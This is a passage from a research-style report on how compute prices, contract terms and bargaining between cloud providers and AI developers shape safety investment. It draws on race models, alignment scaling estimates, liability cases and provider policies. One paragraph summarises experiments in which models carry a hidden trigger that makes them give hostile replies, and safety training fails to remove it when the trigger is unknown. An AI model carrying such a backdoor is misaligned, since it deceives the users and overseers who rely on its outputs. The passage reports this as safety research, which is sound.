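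Claim 4 concerns a developer that takes safety more seriously than its rival. Suppose one developer correctly believes that A is 10, while the other believes that A is higher and so underestimates how hard safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the second developer greatly overestimates A, it is better to give the discount to the first. The overconfident developer would spend little on safety even with a large lead, so the best remedy is to make it less likely to win. This result no longer holds if losing developers can also cause disasters.

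When the gap in beliefs is smaller, giving the discount to the overconfident developer can be safer. A lead reduces its need to race, so it spends more on safety, and its careful rival will not give up much safety to catch up. If the careful developer got the discount, its rival would fall behind and take more risks, perhaps more than the careful developer could offset. Jensen and colleagues found the same pattern when the developers differed in how much they expected to lose from a disaster. For many values of the other parameters, it was better to help the less worried one. An unconditional discount for the developer with the best reputation for safety could therefore increase the risk.

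*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this reasoning. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Players tended to make fewer unsafe choices when they were ahead, while those who fell behind still had a reason to take risks. Players were also more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Because these were individuals playing a simplified game, the experiment is better evidence about the psychology of racing than about how a company with a board and investors would behave.

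A provider setting a uniform price needs to know only which side of α/β the industry is on, but one charging developers different prices also has to know how productive each developer is, what each believes about safety and whether losing developers are dangerous. Jensen and colleagues assumed that whoever sets the prices can observe the developers' characteristics, but a developer hoping for a discount would have an incentive to misrepresent them.

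### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer rather than proving them algebraically. They solved the model for many combinations of parameters, letting each developer respond to the other until neither wanted to change, and accepted a claim if it held for every combination they tried. They describe the claims as "robust observations about the model's behavior". Claim 1 also follows from the developers' best choices, as shown above, but the support for the conditions on discounts in Claims 3 and 4 depends on how well the tested combinations cover realistic cases.

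Jensen and colleagues assume that the prize has a fixed size, so performance matters only relative to rivals. A real developer also earns more from a better AI model when it has no close rivals. A favoured developer might therefore keep using cheap compute to improve performance after its rivals had given up, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that Claim 2 would then no longer be strictly true.

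Claim 1 also assumes that developers cannot enter or leave the race. Cheaper compute might attract new developers, and more expensive compute might drive out the weakest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how the number of developers affects a race in which each chooses how much compute to put into making its AI more capable. If the industry's total risk at a given pace does not depend on the number of developers, adding developers makes each one race harder. If each new developer adds its own risk, every developer may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. A price cut that attracted new developers could therefore increase risk even where Claim 1 predicts an improvement.

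Compute is the only input in Jensen and colleagues' model, although safety work also needs researchers and time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that half of what a developer normally learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If safety depends mainly on people, α is small and so is the threshold α/β, so a higher compute price is more likely to help.

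The developers in the model also choose only once. In reality, they watch each other and adjust, though often with a delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, assumes that rivals can observe a developer's internal progress only after a lag. Time also weakens the effect of the price on speed. In Gan's race model, a developer that halves its research compute finishes in about 22 months instead of 18, because compute keeps growing and research responds less than proportionally to it. Under the same assumptions, a price rise that halved research compute would delay the most capable systems by only about four months.

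Finally, r is the price of one more unit, which is zero for a developer that has not yet used up its take-or-pay minimum. For such a developer, a change in the contract price would affect its finances but not its incentive to choose one use over the other. Claim 1 therefore applies best to capacity bought at the margin, such as Anthropic's short-term compute.

### How safety scales with compute

As developers buy more compute, it matters more which side of the threshold they are on. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. If α and β are both 0.5, and the amount of compute quadrupled each year while its split stayed the same, the odds of safety would fall by 29% a year with θ = 1.5 and rise by 41% a year with θ = 0.5.

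Nobody has measured θ directly, but we can use the model to estimate whether it is above or below the threshold. To hold s constant while performance improves, a developer has to increase its safety compute in proportion to Xp^(θβ/α). If the exponent is below 1, safety compute can grow more slowly than performance compute, θ is below the threshold, and cheaper compute would make developers safer. If the exponent is above 1, a higher price would make them safer.

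*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimates exponents of this kind for several failures, after a search found no earlier work that measured them. The best-documented estimate uses public data on small language models trained to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. Attackers alter a message to fool the classifier, and developers defend it by training it on such attacks. Canale compared models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and recorded how much compute this defensive training took to limit attacks to a success rate of 10% or less. The exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78, so a model with ten times the original training compute needed about four times as much compute for its defence.

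In another study, Canale applied corrective training to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For hidden backdoors, the largest model had 14 billion.

| Failure | Exponent | Suggested side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on text classifiers | 0.60 | Below |
| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | Below |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.48 | Below |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | 0.89 | Undetermined |
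| Hidden backdoor | – | Undetermined |

Three of the five results favour cheap compute, and none clearly favours expensive compute. But the studies could understate the exponents for several reasons. The smaller classifiers had more rounds of training, which probably raised their costs relative to the larger ones. For false answers and risky dispositions, the exponent rose towards 1 among the larger Qwen models. Canale also showed that if the total burden combines several problems that grow at different rates, results from small models are too optimistic, because the fastest-growing problem dominates later. Canale makes no claim about today's most advanced models.

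Canale trained models with a backdoor that made them give a hostile reply whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Developers who knew the trigger could remove this behaviour with 128 to 256 training examples. When they did not know it, safety training failed to remove the behaviour at four of the five model sizes. If developers cannot find a flaw, using more compute for the same method may not help, however low the price.

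The training method can also affect which side of the threshold a developer is on. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, larger models were much less safe. With a method that introduces the training in stages, the larger models were about as safe as the small ones, giving harmful answers to between 2% and 8% of unfamiliar prompts. Each training example takes more compute on a larger model, so compute for safety training increased with model size under both methods. The decline in safety under the standard method therefore suggests an exponent above 1, while the roughly constant safety under the staged method suggests one close to 1. These are rough indications because they come from only three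 model sizes, with a single training run of each.

Monitoring may scale differently from training. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest internal work, which adds about 20% to the compute cost of that work (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If 20% remained enough as models improved, the exponent for monitoring would be 1, the threshold at which the price of compute does not affect this part of safety through the scale of development. The exponent would be higher if more capable models needed closer monitoring.

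The evidence tends to suggest that cheaper compute is safer when failures are known and developers can train them away. For hidden failures and for the largest models, the evidence is too limited to show whether cheaper compute is safer or more dangerous. A single price change could also make a developer's models harder to attack while making another danger worse.

### How much compute goes to safety

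In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The best measurement of what a developer actually spends comes from Anthropic, which proposed a standard way of reporting it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

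In one week of July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The share was about 12% within the work that AI systems led. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they exclude compute for classifiers that detect misuse and for projects that improve both safety and capability. It also said safety research generally needs less compute than training the most advanced models.

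How the price of compute changes a developer's spending on safety depends heavily on what counts as safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute. They would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that a precise definition is hard to give. Under a looser definition, a developer could report a much higher safety share without changing anything it does.

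Even 6% is a large amount of money. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, serving paying customers accounts for at most 27% to 38% of the company's compute spending. If the rest all went to research and development, 6% of that would have been about $400 million in the third quarter of 2026.

In the model, such a low share could have two explanations. One is that Anthropic considers disaster unlikely. In the example with θ = 1, a developer that gave 6% of its compute to safety would have only about a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The other is that extra compute does little for safety (a low α), as Anthropic's remark about the needs of safety research suggests. In the first case, there may be little risk for a lower price to reduce. In the second, the developer would use cheaper compute mostly to improve performance. The share alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, or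 whether θ is above the threshold.

Giving a higher share of compute to safety may also reduce risk less than expected. Gan considered an illustrative scenario in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every developer to give 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5% lowered that chance to 53.6%. When the developers instead agreed on the research pace that was best for them jointly, it fell to 4.1%. Both numbers depend on the assumed scenario, but they suggest that slowing down can reduce risk more than moving compute to safety.

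The same arithmetic limits how much an unconditional discount can increase safety spending. If Anthropic had spent the $990 million saved by a 10% price cut on more compute, and divided that compute in the same proportions as before, only about $40 million would have gone to safety research. To direct more of the savings to safety, the provider would have to attach conditions to the discount. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheaper compute in exchange for a commitment to a certain level of safety.

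## How bargaining over fees divides safety work between supplier and customer

A compute provider has a reason to reward a developer's safe conduct only if the provider benefits. Poor safety may cost the provider money directly, through lawsuits, a damaged reputation or a fall in the value of its shares in the developer. The provider may also gain indirectly, because it can negotiate a higher price if safety work makes the developer's business more profitable. Economists have modelled this indirect gain for companies that sell access to AI models, and some of their results also apply to companies that only rent out chips.

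### Legal liability

Recent lawsuits against cloud companies mostly concern their part in making AI products. In December 2025, the estate of a woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had led him to see her as a threat. The suit accuses Microsoft of approving the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short (Fortune, 2025). A judge let a related federal case continue, which includes claims of defective design and failure to warn (Courthouse News). In a case about the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge also allowed product-liability claims against Google (Futurism). Claims like these are harder to bring against a company that only rents out chips, because it does not design chatbots or approve their release.

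A ruling on internet providers suggests that American courts may be reluctant to hold sellers of raw capacity liable for what their customers do. In March 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a $1 billion verdict that record companies had won against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that those subscribers were downloading music illegally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the court held that Cox would be liable only if it had encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, and that knowing about it was not enough. Two justices objected that internet providers would have little reason to keep cutting off repeat offenders. The case concerned copyright, and courts may treat other harms differently.

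An appeals court had already rejected another claim against Cox, under a rule that makes a company liable if it profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did, so it did not profit directly. If courts applied a similar rule to compute, a provider that took a share of the developer's revenue would be more exposed to liability than one that charged a fixed rent. A clause that let the provider inspect and stop the developer's work could help show that it had a right to supervise, so fear of liability might discourage providers from writing safety conditions.

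In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective components and software liable even if they were not careless, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. It is less clear whether rented capacity counts as a component. The paper also proposes a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, from the compute upwards, so that whoever controls the layer that failed could be held liable. Under such a rule, a compute provider would be liable for a break-in at its data centre but not for a model's dangerous advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes responsibility for AI harms as divided among model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and does not list compute providers.

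### Reputation, unpaid bills and shares

Sellers of raw capacity worry about their customers' reputations. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) warned investors that negative commentary about "the identities and activities of some of our customers" could make it harder to win and keep business. But this was one item in a long list of risks, and a scandal would affect CoreWeave's revenue slowly, mostly through new contracts and renewals, because take-or-pay contracts brought in 98% of that revenue.

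A bankrupt customer would be a more immediate problem for the provider. OpenAI has committed to pay CoreWeave up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030. CoreWeave limits the risk of default with credit checks and prepayments, which average 15% to 25% of a contract's value. It could also rent the chips to someone else. Suppose a developer still owes $10 billion and the chips would bring in $7 billion from other customers, so its bankruptcy would cost the provider $3 billion. Better precautions that cut the yearly chance of an accident that bankrupts the developer from 1% to 0.5% would then save the provider an average of $15 million a year. That would pay for some audits, but it is only 0.15% of what the developer owes. If rental prices had risen since the firms signed, the provider might lose nothing.

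A provider that owns shares in the developer loses money whenever an accident reduces the developer's value, even if the developer can still pay its bills. This applies mainly to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued Over Mother's Murder By Son* (Kang, 2025) describes Microsoft as an "equity stakeholder" in OpenAI. Shares give the provider a reason to do its own safety work well, for example by protecting the model weights on its servers. They give it less reason to demand more care from the developer, which already bears its own losses. And if an accident harms people whom the developer never compensates, the developer's shares may not fall.

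Unpaid bills are the clearest direct risk to a company that only rents out capacity, and even that risk may be small. The company's interest in safety depends heavily on whether it can share in the developer's gains.

### How a supplier profits from safer customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows that a supplier may invest in safety even if accidents cost it nothing. The supplier is a model provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The model provider and the agencies can all make such accidents rarer by training the model on more safety data. They act in this order:

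1. The model provider chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each customer bargains with the model provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each customer decides how much safety work to add.
4. The customers compete for sales.

In the second step, each pair settles on the fee that maximises

(customer's gain from the deal)^(1 − φ) × (model provider's gain from the deal)^φ,

taking the other customers' deals as given. The number φ, between 0 and 1, measures the model provider's bargaining power. With a fixed fee, the model provider receives a share φ of the total gain. If φ is 0.5, it gets half of any extra gain that its safety work creates, but it has already paid the whole cost of that work.

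A customer's level of safety is k + n^ρ, where k is the amount of data the customer adds and n is the model provider's amount, which starts at 1 for a model with no extra safety training. ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how useful the model provider's general data are for the customer's particular task. With ρ = 0.5, 100 units from the model provider are worth 10 units of the customer's own, but the model provider's data help every customer at once.

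More data makes accidents rarer, but each added unit helps less than the one before. Each customer adds data until another unit would cost more than it saves, and the level of safety at that point is its target. If the model provider does more of this work, the customer does correspondingly less, so the customer's safety stays at the target until the model provider's work alone exceeds it.

As long as customers are adding data of their own, the model provider does best by choosing

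n = (ρ · m · φ · h · λ/λp)^(1/(1 − ρ)).

Here m is the number of customers, λ is what a unit of data costs a customer, λp is what it costs the model provider, and h depends on the type of fee. Removing φ and h from the formula gives the amount that would maximise the firms' joint profit. Because φ · h is less than 1 when the customers have any bargaining power, the model provider invests too little.

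### Fixed fees and fees per token

Under a two-part tariff that charges for tokens at cost, h is 1. If the model provider instead earns its profit through a markup on each token, then

h = (2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)) / (2(2 + γ(m − 2))),

where γ measures how easily buyers can substitute one customer's product for another's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With five customers and γ = 0.8, h is about 0.71. The model provider's share of the gain therefore falls from φ to about 0.71φ.

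The markup is a wasteful way to pay the model provider because it raises the customer's cost of serving each buyer, and the customer's competitors respond by expanding at its expense. Each extra dollar paid this way costs the customer about $1.41, so it will agree to pay less in total than it would through a fixed fee.

The next table shows how this affects safety work when φ and ρ are both 0.5, a unit of data costs the model provider $1 and a customer $20, and each of the five customers has a target of 60.

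| | Model provider's data (n) | Worth to each customer | Each customer adds | Level of safety | Cost to all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per token | 314 | 17.7 | 42.3 | 60 | $4,541 |
| Fixed fee, tokens at cost | 625 | 25 | 35 | 60 | $4,124 |
| Lowest joint cost | 2,500 | 50 | 10 | 60 | $3,499 |

The per-token fee halves the model provider's investment, but customers make up the difference, so the products are equally safe and the firms spend more in total. Raising the investment from 625 to 2,500 units would cost the model provider another $1,875 and save its customers $2,500, but the provider would get back only half of that saving, $1,250, through higher fees. Together, the customers could afford to pay for the extra work, but each bargains separately, after the model provider has invested.

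The type of fee does affect the final level of safety when customers do no safety work themselves. Suppose the model provider's work exceeds the customers' target under either fee, and accident costs are inversely proportional to the level of safety. The per-token fee then reduces the provider's investment by about 20% and the level of safety by about 11%.

Competition can make customers invest more in safety than would maximise the firms' joint profit. A customer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors, which raises its own profit but not joint profit. With the same five customers, a cut in one customer's costs raises its own profit by about 3.7 times as much as it raises joint profit. If accident costs again fall in inverse proportion to safety, each customer aims for nearly twice the level of safety that would maximise joint profit. Joint profit leaves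 out harm to people who receive no compensation, so exceeding that level does not necessarily make the products too safe for society.

### Moving costs between the firms

Making a supplier liable may not improve safety. Tsoy considers a law that makes the model provider pay part of the damages that its customers used to pay. The provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and the level of safety stays the same. If the law instead makes the provider pay for harm that neither side paid for before, the provider and its customers both have more to gain from preventing accidents. But they also earn less from each sale, which can outweigh this added incentive if safety work cannot prevent much of the harm.

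A compute provider that had to pay half of a developer's damages could likewise charge more for its chips and leave the developer's conduct unchanged. But the model assumes that customers can always pay what they owe. Hay and Spier favour a rule under which a seller pays whatever a bankrupt buyer cannot. That rule would give the firms a new cost to avoid, rather than shifting an existing one between them.

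Tsoy also assumes that a liable model provider negotiates its customers' safety work together with the fee, so it can insist on a minimum, which amounts to a safety condition. The provider wants this condition because it now pays for its customers' accidents. Tsoy takes for granted that the provider can check whether customers have done the work.

The effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. If a government paid half of the model provider's data costs in the fixed-fee example, the provider would increase its investment from 625 to 2,500 units, but its customers would reduce theirs and the level of safety would stay at 60. Paying half of the customers' costs would raise both their target and the level of safety to about 85, again assuming that accident costs fall in inverse proportion to safety.

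Qian and colleagues studied subsidies for the computing power that model providers use in fine-tuning. Beijing, Shenzhen and other cities offer such subsidies, and Shenzhen's covers up to half of compute costs. In their analysis, the subsidy leads the model provider to charge less for fine-tuning, so its customers train on more data and product quality improves. The benefit to consumers exceeds the cost of the subsidy only if computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap and the subsidy is not too large. These results are about quality in general, so they apply to safety only if buyers notice safety and will pay for it.

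### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a legal minimum for a product's safety can make the product less safe. In the paper's setup, a model provider and one customer first agree how to split the revenue, which is higher for safer products. The provider then raises the model's safety from zero to some level, and the customer decides how much further to raise it.

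Suppose revenue is $4 for each unit of final safety, the firms split it equally, and each firm's cost in dollars is the square of the units of safety it adds. Each firm then adds one unit, because any more would cost it more than its share of the added revenue, which is $2 per unit. Final safety is 2 units, and each firm earns $3.

Now suppose the law requires the customer's product to reach a safety level of 1.8. If the model provider does nothing, the customer has to do all the safety work, which costs $3.24. Its half of the revenue is $3.60, so it still makes $0.36 and stays in business. The model provider also receives $3.60 and has no costs, so it earns more than the $3 it made before. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

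Any minimum between 1.5 and 2 has this effect. Below 1.5, the model provider would lose too much revenue by leaving the work to its customer. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum always backfires if the two firms share the revenue.

The table compares this rule with two stricter ones.

| Legal minimum | Model provider's level | Final safety | Model provider's profit | Customer's profit |
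|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Customer: 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | $3.60 | $0.36 |
| Customer: 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.4 | $4.76 | $0 |
| Model provider: 1.2; customer: 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | $3.36 | $3.36 |

A strict minimum for the customer alone improves safety, but the model provider does just enough to keep its customer in business and takes nearly all the profit. When the law also sets a minimum for the model provider, the product is safer than with no rule and both firms earn more. They could not rely on an informal promise to reach these levels, because once the model provider had reached 1.2 units, the customer would earn more by adding one unit than the promised 1.2. A contract could replace the law if each firm could check the other's work and enforce the agreement.

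The range of harmful rules is wider when the model provider keeps more of the revenue. With a share of 84%, roughly what Anthropic kept on sales through Amazon and Google in 2025, any minimum between about 1.2 and 2 would backfire. A weak safety duty applied only to cloud companies that resell models might therefore lead the models' developers to do less safety work.

### Why the two models disagree

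In Tsoy's model, a safety minimum for customers never makes the product less safe. A minimum below the customers' target changes nothing. A higher one makes customers do more, and the model provider does at least as much as before. With a fixed fee in the earlier example, a minimum of 70 would leave the model provider's investment at 625 units and increase each customer's from 35 to 45. An extremely high minimum could still lead customers to give up using the provider's model.

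Tsoy attributes the difference to the quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining seems particularly important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on a revenue share before anyone invests, so a model provider that stops investing leaves its customer to bear the extra cost. In Tsoy's model, the firms bargain after the model provider has invested. If the provider has invested little, the customer has more work to do, gains less from the deal and agrees to a lower fee.

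To test this, we keep the quadratic costs and the single customer but let the firms agree on a fixed fee after the model provider has invested. Suppose they equally split the revenue left after the customer's costs. The customer now keeps the full $4 from each extra unit of safety, so it adds two units. The model provider still adds one, so final safety is 3. The model provider earns $3 and the customer earns $4.

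Suppose the law then sets a minimum of 2.9, just below what the firms already achieve. If the model provider stopped investing, the customer would have to spend $8.41 to earn $11.60. Only $3.19 would be left to split, and the model provider's profit would fall from $3 to about $1.60, so it keeps investing. In this example, changing the payment is enough to keep the rule from backfiring, even with quadratic costs and no competition.

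### What applies to sellers of raw capacity

Unlike a model provider, a compute provider cannot make its customers' products safer by training the model, so the developer has to do most of the safety work. The compute provider mainly contributes security, and Tsoy's argument about underinvestment applies fairly directly to it. Better protection of a data centre helps every developer that keeps model weights there, but the provider pays the full cost and recovers only part of the gain when it next negotiates prices. Developers can add some protection, but they cannot guard a building that someone else runs, so they may not be able to make up the whole shortfall.

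Outside security, a compute provider has no safety work to cut back, so the backfiring effect disappears. In Laufer and colleagues' example, if the upstream firm could not invest at all, the customer would reach a safety level of only 1 without a rule, and a minimum of 1.8 would raise it to 1.8. The effect could still occur with security if the law set a weak standard for developers alone and the provider's income depended on how secure their models were. The provider might then leave more of the security work to the developers.

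Tsoy's result about fees also partly applies to compute providers, because a markup on each chip-hour raises the developer's cost of serving customers, just as a markup on tokens does. If developers compete closely, the provider would keep more of the gain from its security work by charging a fixed fee and renting out chips at cost. Competition from other providers may have little effect on that security work. In Tsoy's model, rival suppliers reduce the fee but not the investment in safety, as long as customers find it hard to switch.

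In Tsoy's model, customers do their safety work after agreeing on the fee, so they keep everything they gain from it. A developer with a long contract at a fixed price also keeps the whole gain, but one that renews its contract every few months may have to negotiate a new fee after doing the work and share the gain with the provider. The earlier testing programme cost the developer $350 and increased its profit by $425 under a two-part tariff. If the firms had equal bargaining power and renegotiated the fixed fee after the developer had paid for the programme, the provider would take half of the $425. The developer would keep $212.50, which is less than the programme cost, so it would not buy the programme if it expected the renegotiation.

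Short contracts give the provider a financial interest in the developer's safety, but they weaken the developer's own incentive. Because the developer does most of the safety work, a long contract is probably better for the kinds of safety that customers pay for. Under a long contract, the provider would gain little from that work before the contract ended, so it would have little reason of its own to offer a discount for it.

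This bargaining does little to prevent catastrophes, which Tsoy excludes from the model. The accidents in the model are fairly minor, cost the customers money, and become predictably rarer as the firms add safety data. Preventing a catastrophe that mainly harmed third parties would add little to the profit the firms divide, whatever their shares.

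## The conditions of use in today's compute contracts

Compute providers attach conditions to the capacity they sell. Most forbid harmful uses, such as fraud or attacks on computer networks, and let the provider cut off a customer that violates them. The conditions rarely require a developer to take precautions. Large developers also negotiate their own contracts, and OpenAI has persuaded one provider to give up most of its power to enforce its conditions.

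### What customers may not do

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, applies one short list of banned uses to everything it sells. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) bans illegal activity, violations of other people's rights, the promotion of violence or other serious harm, the sexual exploitation of children, attacks on computers and networks, and spam. Google (2025) has similar bans for Google Cloud. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* make its longer *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) part of its standard contract. That policy also bans hiding one's identity, mining cryptocurrency without permission, and deceptive or harmful activities that would damage CoreWeave's reputation. The AWS and CoreWeave policies are older than ChatGPT, and neither mentions AI.

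These rules would apply to a developer that used rented chips to break into a network, but they have little bearing on one that trained a dangerous model without testing it, which may be legal. CoreWeave does ban content that creates a risk to public safety, but the ban appears among rules on threats and harassment, and only a broad reading would apply it to an untested model.

The AWS policy allows AWS to consider a customer's efforts to prevent and remove forbidden activity when deciding whether the customer has broken the rules. A developer that monitors its users might therefore get more lenient treatment after an incident. But AWS has not promised this, so a developer cannot count on it when deciding how much to spend on monitoring.

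### Standard terms and negotiated contracts

AWS has wide powers over customers who accept its standard terms. The Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026) allows AWS to suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use endangers the security of a third party or could make anyone liable. The customer may still have to pay while suspended. AWS can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, and change it by posting a new version online. The Service Terms (AWS, 2026) require customers to supply any information AWS reasonably requests to check that they are following the rules. AWS could therefore introduce a safety condition for all these customers without negotiating with any of them.

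CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, is very different. CoreWeave supplies the machines, and OpenAI installs and manages its own software on them. OpenAI has to obey the law and CoreWeave's use policy. If it breaks either, CoreWeave cannot terminate the contract over that use. Its only remedy is an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers the cost of third-party claims against CoreWeave. CoreWeave can suspend the service if a court or regulator requires it to, if OpenAI fails to pay, or for practical reasons such as agreed maintenance. It cannot tighten the use policy by itself, because the version in the contract's appendix is the one that applies to OpenAI.

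CoreWeave is not allowed to look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it. It can collect technical statistics, such as how much of the capacity is in use, but these must not reveal what OpenAI stores on the machines. OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to become unable to pay its bills in the next four months, and it has 72 hours to report a security incident that affects CoreWeave. The published text does not require OpenAI to report that a model has failed a safety test.

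CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is closer to the standard terms. Any use that violates the policy is a breach of contract, and CoreWeave can terminate if Meta does not fix a material breach in time. Meta would then owe all remaining fees, minus whatever CoreWeave earned by renting the servers to someone else or selling them.

| | AWS, standard terms | CoreWeave, standard policy | CoreWeave and Meta | CoreWeave and OpenAI |
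|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the customer breaks the use policy | Immediate suspension for a material breach; termination if the customer does not fix it | Suspension or termination | Termination if Meta does not fix a material breach | No termination; OpenAI covers third parties' claims |
| What the provider can find out | Customer must answer reasonable requests for information | CoreWeave may investigate suspected violations | Statistics on use; access to investigate fraud and security risks | Technical statistics; access to data only where the law requires it |
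| Customer's duties regarding its users | Answers for them; must suspend violators immediately | Answers for them; must report violations | Answers for them | Answers for them; must make reasonable efforts to suspend violators |

The cost of termination to Meta would depend on the market. Suppose Meta still had $10 billion to pay and CoreWeave could rent the servers to others for $7 billion. Meta would owe CoreWeave the $3 billion difference. If Meta could rent similar capacity elsewhere for $7 billion, it would pay $10 billion in total, the same as if it had kept the contract. The main harm to Meta from the breach would then be the disruption of moving, which could be serious if no other provider had enough chips available.

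Two negotiated contracts are too few to establish a pattern, and other deals are looser. Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX, for example, has a 90-day notice period and is worth $1.25 billion a month at full capacity, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Still, the OpenAI contract suggests that a provider may have less control over a leading developer than over a start-up that accepted its standard terms online.

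### What the indemnity does to incentives

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave caps most liabilities, but not OpenAI's indemnity for unlawful use. If OpenAI's conduct leads someone to sue CoreWeave, OpenAI pays. Unlike a fixed fee, the indemnity gives OpenAI a reason to avoid such conduct, and it does not require CoreWeave to monitor OpenAI.

But the indemnity also weakens CoreWeave's interest in safety. As long as OpenAI can pay, CoreWeave loses little from a lawsuit over OpenAI's conduct, so it has less reason to find out what OpenAI is doing. The indemnity is also less useful if courts treat compute providers as the Supreme Court treated Cox, because few claims against CoreWeave would succeed and OpenAI would have little to reimburse. Nor does the clause help victims who have no claim against CoreWeave.

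### Paying for better security

The OpenAI contract is much more detailed about security. OpenAI has to protect the software and data it puts on the machines, which would include any model weights, and CoreWeave has to protect the facilities and equipment. If both fail to meet their obligations and a third party sues, each pays in proportion to its share of the blame, so neither can expect to avoid paying by leaving all the security work to the other.

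OpenAI can also test CoreWeave's defences by trying to get past them, provided it shares the results, whereas CoreWeave's standard policy forbids such tests without its written consent. The right to inspect thus belongs mainly to the developer, and the provider cannot check the developer's safety work.

If OpenAI wants stricter security than the contract requires, it can ask for it as a new feature. Unless the request is impracticable, CoreWeave will provide it once they agree on a fee that covers CoreWeave's costs plus a margin. This partly addresses the underinvestment that Tsoy described, since OpenAI could order more protection when it had a more dangerous model to guard. OpenAI might still order too little, because some data centre improvements also protect CoreWeave's other customers, who would not pay for them.

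### Extra conditions for hosted models

A cloud company that hosts a model runs it on its own systems and receives each customer's requests, so it can filter them, keep records or refuse to answer. A provider of raw capacity usually cannot do any of this, because the developer controls the software.

AWS imposes more conditions on hosted models and its other AI services than on computing in general. Its Responsible AI Policy (AWS, 2025) bans deliberate disinformation, attempts to get around safety filters, and weapons that can kill without human authorisation. Customers who use AI for decisions that affect people's health, safety or basic rights must assess the risks, test the system and arrange human oversight. They must also tell AWS, if asked, how they intend to use the service.

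The policy covers AI services that AWS provides, including other developers' models, but appears not to cover a developer that rents chips from AWS to train its own model. Under the policy, a clinic that used a hosted model to help with diagnoses would thus have to test its system, but the company that trained the model would have no such duty. Leaving the testing to the clinic may make sense for mistakes specific to that clinic, which knows its patients and staff, but it makes less sense for dangers that arise in training, which the clinic has no means of detecting.

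AWS also sets much more specific conditions for Rekognition, a service that can compare faces in photographs and that police might use to identify suspects. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before police act on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. Police forces must publicly describe how they use the system and what safeguards they have. Sustained surveillance of one person requires an independent review, such as a court order, except in emergencies. AWS has also suspended police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, except in searches for missing people.

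A compute provider could write equally specific conditions for developers, for example about tests before a release. The Rekognition terms also suggest a way to enforce such conditions. AWS cannot tell from its servers whether an officer reviewed a match properly, but journalists, courts and citizens can look for violations when the police force publicly describes its procedures.

Even when a model is hosted, the company that developed it cannot always see how it is used. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock, for example, can fine-tune some models. The original developer cannot access the resulting model, and AWS promises not to look at it except to run the service or comply with the law. If the fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards, the developer would have no direct way to find out.

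### From the developer to the end user

Developers can also set conditions that cloud companies pass on to their customers. Suppose an online pharmacy wants Claude to answer shoppers' questions and buys it through Claude Platform on AWS, a service that Anthropic runs and AWS bills for.

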